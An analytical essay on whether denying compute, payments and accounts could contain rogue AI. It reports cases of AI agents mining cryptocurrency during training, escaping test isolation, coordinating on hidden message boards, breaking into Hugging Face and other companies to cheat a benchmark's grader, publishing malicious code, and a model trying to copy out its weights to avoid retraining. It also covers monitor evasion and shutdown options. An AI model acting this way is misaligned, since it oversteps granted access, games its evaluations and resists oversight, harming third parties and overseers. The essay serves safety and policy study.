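### Survival under pursuit

Denial works partly by shortening the life of each copy, but these tests barely measure how long copies would last. SOCK's monitoring program only records what the agent does. In the Shanghai experiment, the automated process keeps shrinking the original service but never looks for the new one. Nobody tried to stop the spread in Palisade's test, and the researchers ended the international run after less than three hours. In the earlier example, a copy had to last 20 days to pay for a successor, about 180 times as long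 as that run.

The best available guess about how long a rogue deployment would survive is for one inside an AI company, where the agent would not face the barriers that exist outside. METR concluded in its May 2026 report that agents there could plausibly start small rogue deployments. 80,000 Hours reports that METR's tester at Anthropic expected the company to catch one within days, or weeks at most.

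A realistic test would need defenders who investigate and adapt. Researchers could rent machines from several cooperating providers, give an agent permission to spread among them, and have a separate team hunt for the copies. This would be safer than releasing an agent on the open internet. But the providers would know a rogue AI was present, so they would avoid the hardest part of real detection, which is finding a few bad accounts among a hundred thousand honest ones.

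### Ability and disposition

A model that can replicate itself may never try to. In the Palisade experiment, Palisade instructed the agent to break in and make a copy. The Shanghai agents were instructed to keep a service running, and starting another instance was often a sensible way to do that. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves spontaneously.

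Some experiments have led models to try to copy themselves by giving them a strong reason to do so. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. These results show that particular circumstances can trigger the behaviour, but not how often those circumstances arise in ordinary use.

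Refusals aren't a stable measure of disposition either, because a model's refusal rate in one test is a poor guide to what it would do in another, even a similar one. The largest Qwen model refused 62% of the time at the first step of Palisade's chain, never at the second, and 78% of the time at the third.

Rare behaviour is harder still to measure. If a model tried to escape in one run out of 100,000, a test of 122 runs would have about a 0.1% chance of including an attempt. A company that ran the model a million times could expect ten. A clean test record therefore doesn't show that denying resources is unnecessary. The model's own disposition may also hardly matter if a person deliberately releases a replicating agent.

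## Recorded cases of compute taken without permission

Criminal cases can show whether controls hold up against someone who spends months trying to get around them, because people have been smuggling chips, stealing cloud time and hijacking other people's computers for years. Laboratory tests are too short to show this. AI agents have a much shorter record than human criminals, and most of it comes from company tests that affected systems outside the test environment.

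### Smuggled chips

In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips to China through a Florida company, Janford Realtor. According to the Justice Department, the company had never taken part in a property deal. The group allegedly received about $3.9 million from China and used false paperwork and fake contracts to send 400 A100s there between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two further exports, one of ten computers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

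The 400 chips would be enough for two and a half of the 160-GPU clusters described earlier. A rogue AI with a front company might have an easier time than this group, because it could use the chips inside the United States. Its human helpers wouldn't have to do the smuggling that exposed the group to prosecution.

Other smugglers have worked on a larger scale. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months. That is about 5,300 chips, or 33 clusters, assuming a price of $30,000 per chip. During the wider investigation, authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, about a third of the scheme's value.

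### Stolen cloud accounts

In 2019 prosecutors in Seattle charged Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, with mining cryptocurrency on cloud accounts that he had opened in other people's names. He allegedly used the identity and credit card of his main victim, a video-game developer in California, to open accounts with Amazon Web Services and other companies, and then persuaded them to give him more computing power and let him pay later.

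Between October 2017 and February 2018 he used more than $5 million of services without paying. Prosecutors said he was briefly one of Amazon Web Services' largest customers by volume of data. The developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million would rent the 160-GPU cluster for about 21 months.

Ho's case is a bad sign for identity checks, because he did everything remotely, using the real details of someone the cloud companies were glad to have as a customer. An AI system could write the same emails. A large bill eventually exposed the fraud, but by then he had been mining for months.

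Thieves also use stolen accounts to run AI models. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud logins to reach cloud-hosted models. It estimated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. That is six times the daily rent of the 160-GPU cluster, so a rogue AI that stole on this scale would probably attract attention quickly unless it spread the theft over many accounts.

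### Botnets before and after a takedown

Emotet, a botnet that criminals had run since 2014, infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the US Justice Department. In January 2021 police in several countries seized its control servers. That April they used the botnet's update system to remove the malware from infected machines.

Emotet was spreading again by November. Its operators rebuilt it through another botnet, TrickBot, which still controlled infected machines and installed Emotet on them. By March 2022 Lumen, a network company, had counted about 130,000 machines in the revived botnet. That is about 8% of the earlier figure, although the two counts covered different periods and used different methods. The takedown stopped every running copy of Emotet for a time and kept the botnet much smaller for at least a year, but it didn't prevent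 a restart.

A takedown can also be permanent. In 2019 French police and the security company Avast took over the server that controlled Retadup, a botnet used mainly for mining cryptocurrency. They replaced it with one that made the malware delete itself from more than 850,000 computers.

In both cases, a few servers controlled the malware, so the police could reach every infected machine through those servers. Copies of a rogue AI could make their own decisions and might have no such servers to seize. But most of the machines in these botnets were ordinary computers that couldn't run a large model, so a rogue AI would have far fewer suitable machines to hijack than Emotet's operators did.

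### The mining during ROME's training

The first AI case appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper introducing ROME, a model built for long programming tasks. The paper describes agents that diverted GPUs to mine cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The news reports mentioned earlier, of an Alibaba-linked agent that mined without permission, were about this incident.

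Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train AI agents, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team training the agents first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred in different training runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with its records of the agents' activity. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was running code, and the team found from the logs that the agent had started the actions responsible. In one episode, an agent also opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone control the server remotely.

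Nobody had asked for the mining, and the tasks didn't require it. This makes ROME the clearest case so far of an agent using compute for something that could earn money, but it is weaker evidence that the agent wanted the money for itself. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, but doesn't report whose wallet would have received the coins or show the agent's reasoning. The agent might also have copied familiar code without any plan to use the proceeds.

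The account also omits how many GPUs the mining used, how long it lasted, how much it earned and how it ended. The team responded by creating training examples of safe behaviour for later versions of the model.

No chip or cloud rule would have applied, because the developer had already supplied the GPUs. A payment control would have mattered only if the agent had tried to exchange coins for ordinary money or spend them with a seller that checked its customers.

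### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents got online by exploiting a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used the service to leave each other messages.

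Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

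Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They had also taken over a machine someone else was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used it to relay their traffic. They stored files in a stranger's account at a fourth company. This gave the agents some extra computing power, which they used to run commands and move data, but they themselves ran on OpenAI's machines.

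The agents were trying to pass their test, mostly by cheating. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Nearly all were seeking information about the program that scored their answers, and this was the main motive for about 60. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

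Still, 66 of the 100 agents also showed a general interest in getting shared infrastructure or login details. This fits the theoretical claim that resources help with almost any goal. But some agents gave up their chance of passing, and even risked ending their own runs, to test an idea for the others, which an AI that cared mainly about its own survival would be unlikely to do.

These classifications are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading. Redwood Research attributes roughly 5% of the activity to that model and most of the rest to an unreleased research model. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published findings, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

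OpenAI had several early warnings. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy traffic brought down the package service, investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given them access and erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents had built new message boards by the next day.

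Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, after a new alert, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and began to contain them. This was about eight weeks after the first warning and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. In the earlier invented example, a rogue copy needed 20 days to pay for a successor, so a similar delay could let a self-funding population grow.

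Early on 12 July many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think some outside process probably shut these agents down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and contacted Modal, which cut off the agents' access to the relay. The two companies could do this without knowing whose agents they were.

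The agents bought nothing, so payment controls and checks on chip buyers didn't apply. An identity check on cloud customers wouldn't have helped either, because the machine at Modal already belonged to a customer. Hugging Face's sign-up system did block some agents that tried to create accounts, rejecting them as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. OpenAI says it has seen no sign that any agent succeeded in creating an account. The agents still got in because one had found 14 users' login details in a public dataset.

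### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The agents were looking for hidden text in a simulated network. They had been told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

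In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it realised that the company was real and carried on.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen real computers ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used login details from that computer to get further into the company's systems. The agent had considered whether it was on the real internet but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

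In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found all three within two days of starting its review on 23 July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had not detected the activity themselves.

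Anthropic says that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and that no model copied itself to an outside system. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published the report. But the details support the conclusion, because in each run the agent kept working on the assigned exercise, even when it attacked the wrong target.

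The Mythos 5 run also contains a rare example of an AI agent meeting a payment barrier. To publish the package, the agent needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. The email services it tried first required a phone number, and it couldn't find a free one. It tried several ways of getting money to buy a number, but all of them failed. It then got around the payment barrier by finding one free email provider that didn't require a number.

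### Whether the agents used what they already had

If agents mostly misuse access and compute that developers gave them, the developers' own security is the first place to deny them resources. The table separates compute from access because the evidence for each differs.

| Case | Compute the agent ran on | How it got beyond its assigned area | Outside checks it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Supplied for training | Opened a connection to an outside address | None reported |
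| Hugging Face attack | Supplied for testing | Exploited software flaws and used leaked logins | Account sign-up |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Supplied for testing | Used an internet connection left open by mistake, then broke into a company | None reported |
| Mythos 5 | Supplied for testing | Used the same kind of open connection, then published malicious code | Phone number, payment and email sign-up |
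| Anthropic's research model | Supplied for testing | Used the same kind of open connection, then broke into a company | None reported |

The hypothesis holds for compute in every case. The agents didn't have to rent or buy a GPU, and the machines they hijacked only added to the compute they already had. The hypothesis holds only partly for access. The agents in Anthropic's tests already had a route to the internet, but OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier. In all four break-ins, the agents then entered systems they had no permission to use.

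Developers therefore had the first chance to stop these agents. Without any change in the law, they could have closed the internet connections, acted on the first alert, or given each agent less time. OpenAI found that an agent was more likely to join the message board the longer it was allowed to work. The owners of the attacked systems had the next chance, but they had left weak passwords in use or login details in public.

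The five cases agree partly because of how people found them. All of them come from developers' own training or tests, where the developer always supplies the compute. When someone releases an open-weight model on a hijacked server, neither the person nor the model passes through a developer's security. The hypothesis is therefore well supported for systems that start inside an AI company but untested for others.

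Outsiders are now finding some cases too. In September 2026, a researcher reported that a swarm of agents, at least two of them OpenAI's, had broken into a government agency and other organisations (Hof, 2026, *More agents go rogue*).

### Whether any agent survived independently

None of these cases shows sustained independent survival, which would require an AI system to run on compute its developer hadn't supplied, keep acquiring more as it lost machines, and continue after the developer tried to stop it. Activity on OpenAI's message board fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, even though some of the stolen access still worked. The agents had left no copies of themselves running, whereas a botnet's malware stays on the infected machines when its owner goes offline.

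On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. The new agents could continue the earlier agents' work without being copies of them. This resembles Emotet's return through TrickBot, except that OpenAI supplied the new agents and the machines they ran on.

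The human cases are better evidence than the AI cases of how leaky market controls are. Smugglers and fraudsters tried for months to beat those controls and obtained millions of dollars' worth of chips and computing time. The AI agents rarely met such controls. When they did, at Hugging Face's sign-up page and in the search for a phone number, the checks blocked that route but didn't stop them from reaching their goal. The agents were also not trying to live independently, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about whether denial would stop an agent that was trying to.

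Shutting down every copy took time even though one company owned all the machines. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped and that they had locked away the weights. Six days later, they found another version from the same family that was still handling a little traffic and shut it down.

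## Policy analyses of who would enforce denial

OpenAI could hunt down its agents because it owned the machines they ran on. No company or government owns all the machines that a rogue AI might rent or steal, so enforcing denial worldwide would take authority over other people's computers and bank accounts. The strongest objection to denial as a substitute for growth is that this authority would concentrate power, and people favour denial because they want to avoid that. An organisation that could keep every rogue system away from chips and money could do the same to a newspaper, an opposition party or a competitor. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime uses AI to make its rule permanent, among the main dangers of advanced AI.

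How much power an enforcer needs depends on its aim. To destroy every copy, it would have to know what was running on every capable computer, including gaming machines in people's homes. If it only wants to limit growth, it can push a rogue population below the replication threshold without monitoring every computer, so the objection is much weaker against this kind of denial.

### Who could hold the power

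A single AI developer can monitor its own customers and machines. To keep a rogue AI off other companies' machines, it would need their customer records and a way to stop programs on their computers. Its rivals would be unlikely to agree, so it would have to use force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how a developer might hack into competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, run mass media campaigns to get them shut down by law, or threaten them. A developer that could do this would already have the kind of power that denial was supposed to make unnecessary.

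A state can order companies to cut off a rogue AI instead of breaking into computers itself, at least within its own borders. The United States is in the best position, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and run the largest card networks. It would still need a way to match cloud records against payment records and the legal power to suspend a program before anyone knew who was behind it. Existing rules on chips and cloud rental provide little of either.

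Governments may also hesitate until they know whom they are fighting. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, participants played senior American officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes identifying the attacker as a key need in shaping the international response. Hugging Face and Modal avoided this problem in July 2026 because they could lock out the agents without knowing whose they were.

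In early 2025, few experts expected Congress to act soon. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a survey of 24 American specialists, who rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They had limited optimism about most of them and became more sceptical over time. The survey was well before the 2026 break-ins, which may have changed some minds.

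An international body could restrain any one government's use of the system, but it would depend on governments to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites but has no police. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a response. An equivalent for compute would have to inspect data centres and compare the chips it found with sales records. This might work for very large sites, but inspectors would struggle to find clusters of 160 GPUs. A population of rogue AIs that doubled every month would also quadruple during two months of negotiation.

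The remaining option is for banks, exchanges, card networks and cloud companies to refuse suspicious customers individually, as many already do. Each sees only its own customers and can stop only its own service, so none has much power over the whole market. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The market resembles an open environment, but it would have some agreed rules if companies shared alerts and agreed on minimum checks.

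When cloud companies decide separately whom to serve, they protect honest customers but also help rogue AIs. Suppose ten companies each independently turn away 90% of rogue applicants and 1% of honest ones. An honest customer is almost certain to be accepted somewhere, but a rogue AI that applies to all ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one account. If the companies shared a blacklist, a single rejection could shut out the rogue AI everywhere, but whoever controlled the list would have much of the power that the objection is about.

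### One decisive act or many smaller ones

Christiano's remark that a majority can simply stop a minority doesn't specify who would act for the majority. In 2022, Critch and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether the job of preventing anyone from building a dangerous AGI should fall to a single actor. Much of their argument also applies to resource denial.

Critch defines a pivotal act as a single large act that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is using a powerful AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the most extreme form of resource denial. Critch quotes Yudkowsky's argument that there are no "pivotal weak acts", because an AI able to stop every other group from building AGI would be too powerful for people to count on its weakness to keep it safe.

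Slowing down a rogue AI that already exists is a smaller task. A bank can close an account, which is a weak and fairly safe action, and other banks can do the same. It is harder to say whether enough of these weak actions would add up to effective denial.

Critch objects to AI developers even planning a pivotal act. If one developer intends to destroy other companies' hardware, its rivals will hear about it from departing staff. They may fear for their own safety and take more risks to build AGI first. The developer would also have to recruit people willing to violate other companies' property, and might find it hard to trust them. Critch supports building devices that can disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

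Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many institutions could bring about a large change piece by piece, through what he calls a pivotal process. His simplified example is an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. One state might design the emitters while others installed them on their own territory. Critch admits that such a process would be harder to coordinate than a single act, but thinks it would be safer and cause less alarm.

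Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this would take a "world global dictatorship" to run the emitters and monitor every computer. He asked what violence the plan's supporters would use against countries that refused monitoring, and who would keep the enforcers friendly to their citizens. He said he talks about burning GPUs because it makes plain how frightening such plans are, which a vague proposal can hide.

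This is a strong reply to Critch's example, because dividing up the work of building a surveillance system doesn't make the finished system less powerful. The reply is weaker against denial by banks and cloud companies, which mostly use information they already collect and can usually reverse their decisions, for example by unfreezing an account. A commenter who suspected that the emitters would in practice be missiles asked what would happen after a false alarm, or if the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

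Other commenters discussed whether a rogue AI could hack the monitoring system. One argued that software complex enough to recognise rogue AI, and updated constantly, would almost certainly have flaws that an AI could exploit to keep it silent until the AI had moved somewhere safe. Another replied that engineers can build systems that are effectively impossible to hack, but these run fixed code and accept very little outside input. A detector like that couldn't easily learn to recognise new disguises. If different companies use different detectors, a rogue AI that defeats one still faces the others, which supports sharing the process among many institutions.

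One defender of pivotal acts pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to cause harm directly or less harmful overall. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but the shortage of tests did more harm. Similarly, a group of cautious banks may be less likely than a single enforcer to abuse its power, but still let a rogue AI grow. An opponent gave planned pivotal acts only a 2 to 5% chance of being the solution, and thought the disagreement depended partly on whether AI progress would be smooth. That matters for denial too, because banks and cloud companies could adapt to rogue AIs that improved gradually, but might not have time to respond to a sudden jump in capability.

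Another commenter on Critch's earlier post described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which someone with unlimited ability of one kind wouldn't need the other. Denial through banks and cloud companies relies on political ability, so without their cooperation, defenders would need more forceful technology.

### RAND's emergency options

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looks at what the United States could do if cooperation hadn't happened in time. Barnett cited this RAND analysis when he doubted that anyone could destroy every copy. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice, which excludes local measures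 such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. Each explosion would produce strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding could reduce the field tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The attack could cripple power grids that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

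Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. He describes three ways to do it:

- The largest network operators could withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them. If they all did so at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.
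- Governments could disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. Local copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Workers could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. However, there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic would get through.

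A shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and industrial equipment. At best, it would contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove the copies without the internet to coordinate. In the growth model, a shutdown could stop a rogue AI from earning money or renting machines, but it would also slow everyone else's growth, perhaps more than the AI's. A copy on a stolen machine with its own power supply could wait for the network to come back.

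### Software that occupies or hunts

Vermeer's other options would fight the AI on the machines it uses. The first is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power on pointless calculations. They would need to break into machines and keep adapting as the rogue AI tried to remove them. Vermeer would ideally include an off switch, but he notes that the rogue AI might find and use it.

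Vermin programs would also harm the machines' owners. Suppose a server divides its processor time equally among its programs and is running one for its owner and one for a rogue AI. If eight vermin programs arrive, the owner's share and the rogue AI's share each fall from half to a tenth. This would be tolerable on an abandoned machine but not on one that a hospital uses.

The second is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would search for rogue copies and delete them. To win, it might need as much independence as the rogue AI, and its makers might then lose control of it. If they restricted it to keep control, it might lose. Vermeer suggests that greater computing power might make up for the restrictions. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on machines it had broken into.

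But this is close to the growth strategy, since the hunter would win by having far more compute than the rogue AI, and its owners would have to keep adding more if the rogue AI kept growing. Digital vermin waste the computing power they take, but they would give their controllers a foothold on an enormous number of machines, and someone could later replace the pointless calculations with useful ones. Either approach would require building one self-spreading hacking system to stop another.

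Defenders could avoid some of this by offering removal software that owners install and delete as they choose, like an antivirus program. They would then give up the machines whose owners didn't take part.

Vermeer considers the software options more likely to work than the others, though highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't stop a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide, so prevention and advance planning with other countries matter more. His pessimism applies to denial that one country attempts late and alone. If anything, it strengthens the case for checks at banks and cloud companies before a rogue population becomes large.

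### An AI that advises the defenders

A middle position between growth and denial without AI help is to have an aligned AI strengthen other institutions without acquiring more resources for itself. It could look for flaws in a cloud company's sign-up system, write fraud rules for a bank, or fix the software flaws that rogue AIs use to break in. People at those institutions would make the decisions and control the machines. This resembles Critch's suggestion that AI developers should show surprising new abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help put regulation in place.

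Such an AI would gain flexible influence anyway, because an adviser that every large bank trusted would have great standing. Suppose it screened a million account applications a month and flagged 1% of them. If the banks' staff could properly examine only 500 of the 10,000 flagged applications, the AI would in effect decide the other 9,500, as well as the 990,000 it didn't flag. A favoured customer could be among those unflagged applicants and be approved without review.

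The developer might grow as well. If 1,000 banks each paid it $1 million a year for advice, it could use that $1 billion to rent about 57,000 GPUs all year at $2 per GPU-hour. The developer could agree to provide the service at cost, or let banks run copies on their own machines. Running copies locally would limit the developer's income and its access to customer data, but every bank would still use the same model, so one mistake or hidden bias could affect them all.

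Outsiders can check some limits on the AI's role more easily than others. Auditors can inspect how much compute the AI uses, what accounts it can reach, and how much the developer earns. They would find it harder to tell whether its advice is honest. If the AI deliberately approved one bad application in every 10,000, auditors who re-examined 1,000 at random would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, they would need to re-examine about 30,000, and they would have to recognise a bad application when they saw it.

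The banks could reduce this dependence by asking the AI for rules that people can read and test, instead of a verdict on each customer. They could also have another developer's model review the advice, and have staff decide some cases without seeing the advice. These precautions take time, and a rogue AI could study published rules to get around them. Even so, an AI that supplies a tool once has less influence than one the banks consult about every payment. The middle position is therefore more convincing for tasks that end, such as repairing a known software flaw, than for continuous screening.

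### When one lax country or one gap is enough

Even if most countries enforce the rules strictly, a rogue AI could move to one that doesn't. This probably rules out total denial, because one willing host can keep copies running. If the aim is to limit growth, it matters how much compute the host has. A rogue population that rented every AI chip in a country with 1% of the world's compute could easily survive, but it would still be much smaller than the leading AI companies.

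Other countries could also try to stop the host from growing. They could refuse to sell it more chips, and their banks could refuse payments from its data centres. This would be much harder if the host made its own chips or had powerful allies. They would also need to act early, because AIs' compute needs are falling, which makes a fixed stock of chips more useful every year. This again raises Yudkowsky's question about force, since sanctions might not persuade a government that earned a lot from renting to rogue AIs or depended on them for its defence.

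The objection also applies to individual companies and pieces of software, because an attacker needs to find only one gap that defenders missed. One gap may be enough to get in, but a rogue AI needs machines and a way to pay for them for each new copy, so a gap helps it grow only while the gap stays open. If a careless payment company lets a population double every 20 days, the population grows fourfold if the gap is closed after 40 days and 32-fold if it is closed after 100. Defenders who can't prevent gaps can therefore still limit the damage by closing them quickly, although this doesn't help against a catastrophic attack that needs few resources.

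### Burdens on honest users and the misaligned incumbent

Rules may slow careful people more than rogue AIs, which disregard them. The defender of pivotal acts in Critch's comments worried that extra steps would delay the most safety-conscious AI projects and let reckless ones get ahead. An honest developer can easily pass an identity check but may lose weeks if an automated system freezes its account during important work.

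Denial can still help if it slows a rogue AI more than it slows everyone else. Suppose a rogue AI's resources grow at 25% a year and everyone else's at 20%. If rules cut these rates to 15% and 18%, the rogue AI's share of total resources would fall instead of rise. If the same rules cut everyone else's growth to 14%, the rogue AI would still gain share, though more slowly than before. A faster route for trusted customers would reduce the burden of the rules, but it would also make those customers' accounts more valuable to steal.

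A more basic objection is that denial does nothing about an incumbent AI that is misaligned. It already has chips, money and accounts in its owner's name, so it would pass every check. The growth strategy makes this worse by giving the same system more resources. Some forms of denial could help a little if they applied to everyone, because nobody needs to know in advance which AI will attack in order to secure banks and servers. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that being able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect people from an obedient AI in the hands of a criminal, a hostile state or a single company.

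Customer checks lack this advantage because they assume known customers are safer than unknown ones. A misaligned incumbent would be especially dangerous as the banks' adviser, since it could design defences that kept out its rivals but let it in. Institutions that adopt an AI's security advice should therefore be able to restrict that AI too, and should get their plans for doing so from someone else.

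### What the extra time would be for

Even successful denial may only postpone the problem. Yudkowsky argues that GPUs are everywhere and methods keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to build dangerous AI with a smaller share of the world's compute. He expects that two years after the first group could destroy the world, five others could too. On this view, holding back one rogue AI doesn't remove the deadline for finding a lasting solution.

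*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* extends the argument to AIs that obey their owners. If more and more groups control AI that can improve itself, one of them may eventually order an attack, and the first to attack would probably win. To use invented numbers, if each group independently had a 1% chance of ordering an attack each year, the annual risk would be about 5% with five groups and 40% with fifty. Denying compute to rogue systems would not lower this risk unless it also limited how many people could build such AI.

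The essay describes a hoped-for outcome in which the first groups to control such AI declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits and use their AI to enforce the moratorium. They would use that time to work on value alignment, which means building an AI that acts on good values by itself rather than only following orders. One commenter objected that people might be unable to correct such an AI if they had chosen the wrong values, and preferred systems that humans could reverse.

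Enforcing the moratorium would bring back the concentration of power. The essay considers universal surveillance by a coalition of AIs and the people who direct them. It suggests that encryption might protect privacy but leaves open whether this is possible. Denial through banks and cloud companies would gain less time than a worldwide moratorium, but with less surveillance. Defenders could use that time to repair software, agree on international emergency plans and learn how to check whether an AI is aligned. If developers used it only to build more capable systems, they could run out of time with the same problem unsolved and more dangerous AI.
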